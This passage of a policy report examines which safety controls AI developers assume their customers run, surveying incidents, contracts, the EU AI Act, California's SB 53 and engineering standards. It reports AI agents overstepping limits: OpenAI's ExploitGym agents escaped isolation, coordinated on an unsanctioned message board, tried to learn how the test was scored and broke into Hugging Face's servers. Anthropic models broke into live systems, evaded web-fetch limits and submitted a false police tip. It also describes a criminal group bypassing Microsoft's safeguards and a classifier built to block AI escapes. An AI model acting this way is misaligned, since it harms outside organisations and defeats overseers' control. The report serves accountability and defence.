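Companies that run AI models have made many of the same mistakes as cloud customers, such as leaving services open to strangers, losing control of access keys and forgetting old accounts. But the best-documented failures happened at OpenAI and Anthropic while they were running their own models.

### Model servers open to the internet

Ollama is a free program for running downloadable models on one's own computer. By default, only that computer can reach it. An owner can change one setting to use the model from another machine, but a careless change lets anyone on the internet use it too.

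SentinelLABS, a security research group, and the internet-scanning company Censys searched for such servers over 293 days. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 of them in 130 countries, though far fewer were open at any one time. The scans detected 36% of the servers only once, while a core of about 23,000 kept reappearing and accounted for roughly three-quarters of all detections.

About 48% of the servers advertised tool calling, which SentinelLABS considers the most serious risk because a stranger might get the model to run code or fetch private files. The figure probably overstates that risk, because a server can advertise tool calling if its model supports it, even if the owner has never connected a tool. At least 201 servers gave the model standard instructions to drop its safety rules.

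In a separate, smaller scan described in *Ollama Drama*, Censys sent two harmless questions to 10,600 public servers to check whether strangers could use the models. About 1,500 servers (14%) answered at least one. More than a quarter of the Ollama servers were not on the program's usual port (the numbered channel a service listens on), so a scan of that port alone would have missed them.

An open server gives attackers little new capability, because they could download the same models (most commonly versions of Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2) themselves. They do get free computing, and their traffic appears to come from someone else's home or office. The server's owner has more to lose, especially if the model can read company documents.

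Warning the owners of the Ollama servers would also be difficult. UpGuard could write to the 47 organisations whose Power Apps data it found, but SentinelLABS could not classify the type of network behind 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method.

### Stolen access to hosted models

Software usually identifies itself to a hosted model with an API key, a long secret string. Anyone who obtains the key can send requests in the customer's name and at the customer's expense.

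Microsoft sued a group in December 2024 for using its customers' keys in this way. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the group used stolen keys and custom software to generate thousands of harmful images through the Azure OpenAI Service, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the group Storm-2139 and says that some members created the tools, others resold access with instructions for misusing it, and end users made the images. According to the complaint, some members had similar tools for other companies' AI services.

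If the plaintiff's allegations are right, two protections failed: customers lost control of their keys, and the group's software got around Microsoft's own safety measures. A stolen key alone should have given the thieves only the customer's filtered service.

Microsoft lets approved customers fully control their content filters, and lets some customers with sensitive data apply to change how it monitors them for abuse. A thief with one of these customers' keys might face fewer safeguards than one with an ordinary key. The same might be true of a thief using an account approved for a restricted model.

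Microsoft's customer agreement makes customers responsible to Microsoft for controlling who uses the service, but their access keys can still be stolen. A theft doesn't prove that the customer was careless. An engineer may have accidentally published the key in shared code, but malware can also steal one from a company that follows good practice.

### The password at Paradox.ai

Paradox.ai supplies a chatbot that screens job applicants for McDonald's restaurants. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into its administration site through an old test account whose username and password were both "123456". A second flaw let them open other applicants' records. They estimated that they could have accessed up to 64 million records, looked at only a handful, and reported the problem. Paradox.ai fixed it within about a day and said nobody had logged in to the account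 since 2019.

The missing control was closing accounts that nobody should be using, which ARC also needs federal agencies to do. Krebs on Security reported that Paradox.ai had announced a successful SOC 2 Type 2 audit in 2019, so the account survived even though the company had paid an auditor to test its controls at least once. A better model would have made no difference, because the researchers never had to trick the chatbot.

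### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

A developer that deploys its own model knows it better than any customer does and employs security specialists, so its failures are some evidence of how hard it is to maintain controls.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but both restrictions failed. Most of the trouble came from an unreleased research model.

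Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended.

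The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its products or customer data.

OpenAI had several warnings before it understood what was happening.

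| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not grasp the significance |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken over a shared internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
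| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before the last of these alerts. DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro assumed that a company's ordinary oversight would stop all but the most skilled saboteurs. OpenAI's staff investigated the right test two weeks before the attack and let it continue, which is a reason to ask for evidence for that assumption.

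### Would production safeguards have prevented it?

On 1 September, two days before it published the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it believed that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. Its technical report had made a weaker claim six days earlier, that these safeguards would have *detected* the activity as unsafe. OpenAI gave three pieces of evidence:

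- Its classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity work would have flagged the model's high-risk ExploitGym answers. OpenAI had switched them off on purpose, to measure what the models could do.
- The instructions and harness from its own products can cut a model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold.
- Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.

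OpenAI describes the experiments behind the last two as preliminary. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when there are many agents. As an invented example, if 1,000 of 20,000 agents would have attacked without the instructions, ten would still attack with them. METR traced the main message board to a single agent. The other layers might well have stopped those ten, but OpenAI does not report testing all the layers together.

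OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its monitoring system as of August, with safeguards added later, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. A page helps only if someone then stops the run, and on 27 June the on-call staff had decided not to.

Not all customers have these production safeguards. The instructions and harness belong to OpenAI's products (OpenAI names ChatGPT in one place and Codex in another), so a customer that builds its own agent on the API has to supply both. Auto-review is a Codex mode that OpenAI recommends to customers. The classifiers cover ordinary API customers, but OpenAI relaxes its cyber safeguards for the vetted security teams whose work most resembles ExploitGym. If such a team built its own agent, preventing a similar incident would depend largely on the team's own controls. OpenAI doesn't mention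 this dependence in its statement about "production safeguards".

METR did not check the claim. OpenAI's planned remediation was outside its investigation, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. METR's own findings also have limits. Its researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

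Better training may reduce the need for outside controls. OpenAI simulated the incident, giving models the opportunity to attack nearby infrastructure instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

### Anthropic's tests on live systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that three Anthropic models had broken into three organisations' systems. Anthropic ran the tests with a partner, Irregular, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet.

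A written list of who does what is meant to prevent this kind of misunderstanding. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so a model that believed this had reason to think its targets were not real. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic's later, much wider search found four cases, all in tests that the same partner had built.

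Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that can block an attempted escape before the action runs, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic also reviewed recent internal tests of unreleased models and found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of systems outside the sandbox. Anthropic is more cautious than OpenAI about what its production safeguards would have done, and says only that they would add a layer of defence that these incidents lacked.

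In October, Anthropic disclosed model behaviour that it considered much less severe than the earlier break-ins. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and evading the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

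*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a form indicating that it might have information about one of them. Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

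Anthropic had given an agent a live browser and an open-ended task, and nothing outside the model stopped it from submitting forms. This failure didn't require an attacker or an especially capable model. A rule in the browser software that held every form for approval would have prevented it. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has now cut live web access for its internal evaluations. A customer whose product fills in web forms can't do that, so it has to decide which forms its agent may submit.

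### Which safety claims relied on the missing controls

| Case | Missing control | Who was meant to run it | Published safety claim that relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Ollama servers | A private address or a login | Whoever ran the server | None known that names this control. Meta expected companies building on Llama 3.1 to add safeguards |
| Storm-2139 | Secrecy of access keys | Microsoft's customers | Yes. Microsoft says it limits the service to eligible customers, and a stolen key bypasses that check |
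| Paradox.ai | Closing an unused account | Paradox.ai | None known |
| Hugging Face | Isolated agents, monitoring and prompt action on alerts | OpenAI | None known for a released model |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | A test environment with no internet access | Anthropic and its partner, with a misunderstanding between them | None known |
| Anthropic's agents on live websites | Limits on what an agent could submit or reach | Anthropic | None known |

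Only the Storm-2139 case clearly involves a published claim that relied on the missing control, and the company hosting the model made that claim. The closest example for a developer is the unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, because restricting access was the safeguard.

The public record therefore contains good evidence that these controls fail, even at well-resourced companies, but little direct evidence that a customer's failure has made a developer's safety claim false. One reason may be that the claims are too general to test against an incident. If a system card doesn't state that customers must protect their keys, the theft of a key doesn't contradict the card, however the thief uses the model.

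Astra has made OpenAI's position clearer. OpenAI says its safeguards for models with such cyber abilities must also be able to contain misaligned actions inside the company. If its agents escaped again, the incident would be evidence against a claim OpenAI has published.

### What the incidents leave out

OpenAI and Anthropic could reconstruct what their agents had done because they had kept the transcripts. Many customers could not do the same, since a small company may never have logged its agent's actions, and under zero data retention the developer has no stored conversations to search either. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, and a company with no such prompt may never look. If it does find something, it may prefer not to tell anyone. The known cases are probably a small part of the total, skewed towards companies that investigate themselves and publish the results.

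The developers' incidents also happened under unusual conditions. OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards, assigned some unsolvable tasks, and let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. The share of agents that joined the attack is therefore weak evidence of how often a customer's invoice agent will misbehave.

Incident reports are more useful if they identify which controls were running. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether a control was missing or was present and failed, and the two problems need different remedies. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active, what the root cause was, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

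Internet scans do not rely on companies to report problems, but they measure exposure rather than harm and, like the searches for open storage buckets, miss anything that is not publicly visible. They also do not count all deployments, so they cannot show what share is exposed. In the SentinelLABS study, for example, the share of computers running Ollama that were exposed at some point would be about 18% or under 1%, given hypothetical totals of one million or 20 million.

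There are no public figures on what share of deployers maintain the controls a developer might assume, such as sending safety identifiers, answering alerts, isolating agents or keeping keys secret. OpenAI could count the identifiers it receives, but measuring most of the other controls would require asking deployers or testing their products.

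## What laws and contracts require each side to disclose and do

A developer can ask its customers whether they isolate their agents or respond to alerts, but whether customers must answer depends mostly on their contracts. Developers also impose most duties on deployers through contracts, because frontier AI laws mainly bind the companies that train the models.

### What deployers agree to

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who sends input to its models, including companies that use Claude through another company's cloud and the end users of their products. Its strictest duties cover advice and decisions about individuals in 11 areas, such as medicine, credit and employment. A qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before anyone receives or acts on it. The deployer must also tell the individual that AI was involved.

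These rules would apply to only part of what the accounting assistant does. If the business owner asks whether she can deduct a van from her own taxes, a qualified person has to check the answer before she sees it. A general explanation of how deductions work doesn't need review. Paying an invoice she has already approved doesn't either, because Anthropic exempts actions that carry out a person's decision.

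Anthropic requires more safeguards for machines than for software agents. A deployer that lets Claude operate a robot arm near people without approving each movement must have someone who can stop the arm at any time. The arm must stop or hold a safe position if the connection fails, and something other than the model must enforce any limits on the arm's speed and force. For an agent that moves money, the deployer must ensure that the agent complies with Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic does not require limits enforced outside the model. A spending cap in the payment service would limit the harm from an agent's mistakes, much as a speed limit does for a robot.

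Anthropic's high-risk requirements previously applied only to outputs that consumers see. The current policy has no such restriction, so the requirements also apply to a company that uses Claude internally to rank job applicants.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid customers to automate high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review. These areas include financial activities, and the rule covers transactions that materially affect a person's interests. OpenAI doesn't specify an amount, so the accounting company has to judge whether the rule covers a $480 payment or only payments large enough to endanger the owner's business. This wording took effect on 20 November, and OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes it as a clarification of the existing requirements.

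Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) make customers solely responsible for what their agents do. Customers decide how much supervision an agent needs, but they may not automatically bypass a request for human confirmation. They also may not use the Gemini API in clinical practice or in a product that people under 18 are likely to use. Anthropic allows products for minors, with extra safeguards. Google's ban avoids relying on those safeguards, provided that customers obey it.

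| Control | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking who end users are | Not required | Not required, though OpenAI recommends safety identifiers | Not required |
| Human review | Required for high-risk advice and decisions | Required for high-stakes actions in sensitive areas | Customers may not automatically bypass a confirmation request |
| Content filters | Customers may not bypass Anthropic's safeguards | Customers may not circumvent OpenAI's safeguards, and its moderation tools are optional | Customers choose the settings, and Google may review looser ones |
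| Limits on agents | Independent limits required only for hazardous machines | Users must set "appropriate limits" on OpenAI's own agentic features | Left to the customer |

Guidance in a product guide can also become binding through the contract, so whoever drafts the guide may be deciding what customers are legally obliged to do. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require customers to use the API in accordance with its documentation. The guide tells customers not to keep retrying a blocked workflow, so OpenAI could argue that a customer whose software does this breaks the contract. It would have a much weaker argument against a customer that sends no safety identifiers, since the documentation only recommends them.

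Even a binding rule may depend on a control that the contract does not require. Anthropic's policy forbids customers from giving access to anyone the company has banned. A deployer can reliably obey that rule only if it can recognise banned people, but the policy does not require it to check identities.

### Whether the developer can check

Until October 2022, OpenAI required developers to submit their applications and wait for approval before launching them. That month it let them launch without waiting, and in November, three weeks before releasing ChatGPT, it stopped requiring companies to register their applications, saying it would monitor for violations instead. Reviewing every application would be far more work today, but the old procedure gave OpenAI a chance to ask about a missing control before anyone exploited it.

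OpenAI still requires prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models, which seem to include gateways like Vercel's. The accounting company does not need approval just because a feature of its product runs on Astra.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and how they use the service. Anthropic could ask the accounting company how it keeps out banned users. But the requests must support compliance with the usage policy, so a customer might refuse to answer questions about a control the policy does not mention. The terms give Anthropic no express right to inspect a customer's systems or test its controls.

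Google has the closest thing to a right of audit. Its general API terms (Google, 2021), which also apply to Gemini, say that it may monitor customers' compliance, including by accessing and using their applications, and that customers may not interfere. A Google employee could sign up for the accounting product with a throwaway email address to find out whether the company checks the address, but could not tell from the product whether the company's staff read their alerts or whether its agent runs in a sandbox.

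Audit reports currently go from developers to customers. The services agreement that OpenAI used in May 2025 let a customer request a copy of the latest independent audit of OpenAI's security once a year. A newer agreement has applied since January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. A developer that relied on its largest customers' controls could ask them for similar reports.

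The 2025 agreement also let OpenAI ask a customer to suspend an end user's account, and suspend the account itself if the customer didn't act promptly. OpenAI could therefore act without the customer's cooperation, but it first had to identify the account.

All three companies can cut off a customer that breaks the rules, and Google can do so without notice. Suspension works best against violations that the developer can see. A deployer that never checks identities may send only ordinary requests for a year, until someone misuses its product. A developer may also hesitate to suspend a large customer over a weakness that has not yet caused harm, because it would lose the revenue.

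Contracts also give deployers financial reasons to be careful. If a customer's use violates the usage policy and someone sues Anthropic over it, Anthropic can require the customer to defend the claim and pay any damages the court awards. The contract caps each side's other liabilities at the fees paid over the previous 12 months, but it does not cap this one. However, the customer may not have enough money to pay. If a court awarded $50 million and the accounting company had $3 million, most of the loss would fall on someone else.

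OpenAI gives API customers a narrow incentive to keep filters on. It normally protects them against claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property, but withdraws that protection if they disabled or did not use the relevant safety features. A company that turned off a self-harm filter would lose little under this rule, because that filter is unrelated to intellectual property.

### The EU AI Act

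The European Union's AI Act uses "deployer" more narrowly than most AI companies do. Under the Act, a provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name, while a deployer uses a system in its work. OpenAI is therefore the provider of Astra, the accounting company is the provider of the assistant it builds on Astra, and the owner's business is the deployer. The Act calls companies like the accounting company "downstream providers".

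Article 53 sets out what the provider of a general-purpose model must tell downstream providers. It has applied to new models since August 2025. The documentation must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into;
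- the acceptable use policy and the licence;
- how the model interacts with outside hardware and software;
- the technical means needed to integrate it, such as instructions for use;
- its architecture, its input and output formats, and information about its training data.

A developer could describe assumed controls under the model's limitations or in the instructions for use, but it could also complete every item in Annex XII without stating which controls its safety argument depends on. Models with a free and open-source licence are exempt from this documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Companies that build on the exempt models usually have to supply more of the safeguards themselves.

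The EU AI Act imposes heavier duties for high-risk systems, which include those used to screen job applicants or assess a person's creditworthiness. Under Article 25, another company can take on the provider's duties by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying it, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a recruitment agency that used a general office assistant to rank applicants could become the provider and have to manage the system's risks and document how it works.

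The original provider would then have to cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, an exception which gives suppliers an incentive to write broad exclusions. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers, including suppliers of general-purpose models, on the information, technical access and help the provider needs. A recruitment software company could use that agreement to ask which controls the model's developer expects it to run.

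The Act's rules for deployers of high-risk systems are its closest equivalent to the arrangement in audit reports. Articles 13 and 14 require the provider to identify suitable human oversight measures, including any that the deployer should carry out, and describe them in the instructions. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow those instructions and assign oversight to competent people with enough authority. The deployer must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

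Deployers do not have to send routine proof that they do all this. Article 27 requires a little more of some deployers, such as public bodies and banks that assess individuals' credit. Before first using the system, they must assess its effects on people's rights, describe how they will carry out the oversight measures, and notify the authorities. The description is useful, but an agency could write it and then fail to train its staff.

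The duties in Articles 25 to 27 do not apply yet. Most were due in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety laws. Even then, an ordinary invoice agent would probably not count as high-risk, and neither would most general products that a banned user might turn to for help with a weapon.

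### The code of practice

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk and requires developers to send a report on each one to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers.

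In that report, the developer describes how it expects people to use the model and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also set out the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If OpenAI's argument about biological weapons depends on API customers keeping banned users out, widespread failure to do so should be one of those conditions. This rule gives a regulator a clearer basis than any other current rule for asking a developer about the controls it assumes deployers maintain.

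A developer might write in its report only that its justification would fail if its safeguards became much less effective. The AI Office would then have to ask which safeguards depend on customers. Customers may never see the report, because the code requires developers to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Developers can also remove sensitive details from the summary.

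Under the safety chapter, customers mainly supply information and receive tools. Developers must monitor their models after release and tell downstream providers how to report serious incidents. The chapter's examples of safety measures include giving only vetted users access and offering tools that other companies can use to reduce risk. A developer could count a good monitoring tool as a mitigation even if few customers had installed it, unless the AI Office asked how many had.

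The code's separate transparency chapter also lets the accounting company ask the developer for further information that the company needs to understand the model's limitations or comply with the Act. The developer should normally answer within 14 days. The company could reasonably ask, "Which of your safeguards depend on us?", but a company that had never thought about safety identifiers probably would not know to ask.

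### California and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to publish more about catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce these risks, use outside evaluators and respond to incidents.

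SB 53 also requires a developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and states the model's intended uses and any generally applicable "restrictions or conditions" on its use. The developer could list the controls it assumes deployers will maintain among those conditions. It could probably also comply by linking to its usage policy, which prohibits people from making weapons but does not specify which customer controls make that prohibition effective. SB 53 does not require deployers to run the controls.

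The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. California's attorney general might have a case against a developer that claimed its bans keep dangerous users away from a model while knowing that most of its customers let banned people sign up again. A case against a developer that mentioned bans only in general terms would be harder to bring, and the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith.

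SB 53 builds on safety policies that companies were already writing voluntarily. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of 12 companies and identified nine components that many shared, including capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment. Eleven policies covered safeguards for deployed models, but controls run by customers were not one of the nine components. A law that requires companies to describe their existing practices is unlikely by itself to lead them to address customer-run controls.

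*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), describes the thinking behind California's SB 53. The state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies then verify their claims. The report supports this approach as a first step, but argues that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

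Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also note that California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be. A detailed framework could separate the safeguards that a developer runs from those it expects of customers, while a vaguer one could describe both as "deployment mitigations". Verification would be harder when a claim depends on what thousands of customers do, because an official needs evidence from at least some of them and SB 53 does not require them to provide any. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so they may follow California's choices.

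Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in Congress in September 2025, but it has not become law. The bill would let people harmed by an AI system sue the developer for a defective design or for inadequate instructions and warnings. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts with deployers to unreasonably limit their liability.

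A developer facing such lawsuits would have good reason to warn customers about every control they need. It might also warn them about many they do not need, because a long list is easy to write and could help in court. The accounting company would then have to find the two or three important controls among dozens.

### What none of the rules require

| Rule | Does the developer have to name the customer controls its safety claim needs? | Does the deployer have to prove it runs them? |
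|---|---|---|
| Developers' policies and terms | No | No, though Anthropic can request information and Google can use the customer's product |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | No | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (postponed) | The system's provider must name oversight measures, but not in connection with the model developer's safety claim | No, though some deployers must describe their measures to the authorities |
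| Code of practice | Not expressly, though the controls may belong in the confidential report | No |
| SB 53 | No | No |
| AI LEAD Act (proposed) | Not directly, but the developer could be liable for inadequate warnings | No |

A developer could comply with everything in this table and still publish a system card without making clear what customers must do for the safety claim to hold. Audit reports prevent this by listing the customer controls that the auditor's opinion depends on. The AI rules include parts of this approach, but they do not link a published safety claim to a named control and to evidence from the customer that the control is in place.

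### Who should have the duty

A long-standing idea in law and economics, associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, is that the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost should pay for the harm if it happens. With AI models, that party differs from one control to another and between the steps needed to maintain each control.

Developers can identify the necessary controls with far less work than their customers can. OpenAI wrote the internal Safeguards Report on Astra and knows which measures its leaders relied on when they approved the launch. In an invented example, OpenAI's staff might take 200 hours to list the controls they assumed. If 10,000 customers each spent ten hours trying to work them out from public documents, they would use 100,000 hours, and many would still guess wrong.

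Developers can also apply a control to every customer at once, as Snowflake did with its login rules. This is a strong reason to make developers responsible for any control they can enforce from their own servers, even if their contracts currently assign it to the customer.

The deployer is better placed than the developer to run controls that depend on the setting. The accounting company knows which suppliers a client trusts, and only the company can make its staff answer an alert at night. If the developer had to pay for every accident, the company would have less reason to spend money on these controls, and the developer might demand access to customers' confidential systems or refuse to serve small companies.

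Making deployers responsible has problems. A firm with five employees cannot assess a model as thoroughly as its developer can, and it could not compensate the victims of a large attack. Strict duties might also push some firms towards downloadable models, which they could run without any developer watching for misuse. That risk is greatest if the paperwork is heavy and the downloadable models are nearly as good as the hosted ones. It therefore makes sense to require less of firms deploying an assistant that only drafts emails than of firms deploying an agent that can write exploits.

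The more persuasive division of duties has developers name the controls their safety claims depend on and enforce those they can, while deployers run the rest and provide evidence that they do. If a developer cannot get that evidence for a control, it should leave the control out of its safety calculation. This would raise its risk estimate and so give it a commercial reason to find out what its customers actually do.

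## How to write the assumed controls down

A developer that names the controls its safety claims depend on has to describe them precisely enough for customers to act on. An entry such as "customers should monitor their agents appropriately" gives an engineer nothing to set up and an auditor nothing to check. A usable entry for one control would state:

- the safety claim that the control supports;
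- the access routes and interfaces it applies to;
- who runs it;
- the exact setting or action, with any number or deadline;
- what happens to the claim if the control is absent;
- how someone can check it;
- the date or event that makes the entry expire.

Product guides for AI models already contain many exact settings, but they don't always connect a setting to a safety claim. For example, OpenAI tells customers to keep blocked users from opening new accounts, but doesn't tell them that its safety argument about biological weapons relies partly on bans. Suppliers of car parts, railway signals and security products have for years listed the controls they assume their customers will maintain.

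### Car parts for an unknown vehicle

In ISO 26262, a "safety element out of context" is a car part that its supplier analyses without knowing which vehicle it will go into. The supplier publishes its assumptions about the rest of the vehicle as "assumptions of use". The chipmaker Renesas explains that a company can use the part if it establishes, while building the part into a product, that these assumptions are valid.

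Microchip, another chipmaker, tells companies that use certain chips in safety-related products to fulfil every assumption in the chips' safety manual. A company that can't fulfil one can instead show that an alternative works about as well, show that the assumption is irrelevant because its product doesn't use that part of the chip, or estimate how much the unmet assumption raises the failure rate. If it does none of these, Microchip's failure analysis is not valid for its product.

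AI developers could adopt this rule almost unchanged. Suppose a developer expects each customer to have someone on call at night who can stop a misbehaving agent. A firm with five employees may not be able to do that, but it could get the same protection by switching the agent off at 6 p.m. If the firm does neither, the developer's published risk estimate doesn't apply to it.

Microchip's *System-level Software Safety Requirements* includes an assumption that closely resembles alert handling. The chip can record a fault, but the customer's code must check the chip's status registers, act on any fault and return to a safe state. An OpenAI customer is in much the same position if it makes requests that OpenAI can monitor but not stop. Texas Instruments (2023) similarly assumes, for some of its processors, that an outside device will notice if the processor stops responding.

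The chipmakers' lists also have weaknesses. Microchip's *System-level Hardware Safety Requirements* usefully pairs each assumption with a test, but one entry requires "proper" bypass capacitors (parts that steady the power supply) without defining "proper". Microchip also describes the list as a superset, so each customer has to work out which entries apply to its product, as federal agencies do with ARC's list.

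### Railway signalling

EN 50129, the European standard for electronic signalling systems, calls the equivalent entries safety-related application conditions. The edition published by the Dutch standards body NEN (2018) requires the supplier to link each condition to at least one hazard. If the supplier cannot find one, either the condition does not belong on the list or the hazard analysis is incomplete. Each condition also needs a named receiver, such as the operator or the maintenance staff. The receiver must be able to understand the condition without other documents, and an auditor must be able to check it.

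The standard's template has fields for an identifier, a short title, the condition's origin, the hazard, the receiver, the text and examples of how to comply. It has no separate field for an expiry date or for the effect on the safety argument if someone ignores the condition.

EN 50129 also deals with chains of companies. Suppose a signal maker's safety case depends on someone inspecting each signal every six months. The company that installs the signals at a station must either show that it has fulfilled this condition or pass it on to the railway that will maintain the signals. The station's own safety case must account for every inherited condition, and it can conclude only that the system is safe enough if people comply with the conditions passed on.

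The accounting company from the earlier examples could treat a condition about approving large payments in the same way. It would meet part of the condition by building an approval step that the agent cannot bypass, and pass the rest on to the business owner, who has to read each request before approving it. If the company never tells her this, the developer is relying on her for a check she doesn't know she has to make.

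The standard also warns about long lists. More generic products usually need more conditions because the supplier knows less about how customers will use them, and few products are as generic as a frontier model. According to NEN, suppliers should list only the necessary conditions and avoid any that a better design would remove. For example, a developer that can stop an agent automatically on every interface needs less from its customers' on-call staff.

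A newer edition of EN 50129 appeared in May 2026. The foreword to the British version, BSI's *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), does not list application conditions among the significant technical changes.

### How assumptions can empty a certificate

Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems and smart cards. A vendor describes the threats to its product and divides the work of countering them between the product and the environment where customers use it. The customers' share appears under "security objectives for the operational environment". Examples in Common Criteria's *CC:2022* (2022) include training users before they work with the product and allowing only administrators and supervised maintenance staff physical access to it.

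Evaluators treat assumptions about the product's environment as true and do not check whether any customer meets them. Under the rules, these assumptions "are not tested in any way". Evaluators can challenge assumptions that are unrealistic for the type of product, and a vendor may not assume anything about the behaviour of the product itself, since the evaluators examine that. But if evidence about another company's component is unavailable, the component counts as part of the environment, and the vendor states as an objective that it works as intended. An AI developer that followed this rule could rely on a cloud company's misuse filter without anyone testing it.

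In October 2002, Microsoft announced a Common Criteria certificate for Windows 2000. The evaluators had used requirements meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection only from accidental or casual attempts to breach security. Jonathan Shapiro, in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, translated this as advice not to connect the computer to the internet or use email. He concluded that the certificate gave buyers reasonable confidence only that Windows 2000 met an inadequate set of requirements.

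Shapiro's translation was harsher than the original text, which excluded determined, well-funded attackers but did not mention email. He also acknowledged that no more complete set of standard requirements for operating systems existed at the time. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) argued more modestly that the certificate showed Windows 2000 to be "securable" rather than secure. That is reasonable, but a buyer who saw only the word "certified" could easily have expected more.

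An AI developer could weaken a safety claim in the same way by assuming that its customers keep out malicious users. The claim that its model does not help terrorists would then be true almost by definition. Publishing the assumption would not fix this, because the assumptions behind the Windows certificate were also public.

### The AI Controls Matrix

The *AI Controls Matrix* divides controls among the companies involved in an AI product. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for cloud computing, released the first version as a free spreadsheet in 2025. That version has 243 control objectives in 18 domains. It classifies each control by type, the part of the system and stage of the model's life it concerns, the threats it addresses and who typically owns it. According to Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, the model provider owns some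 controls, the customer owns others, and the two share the rest.

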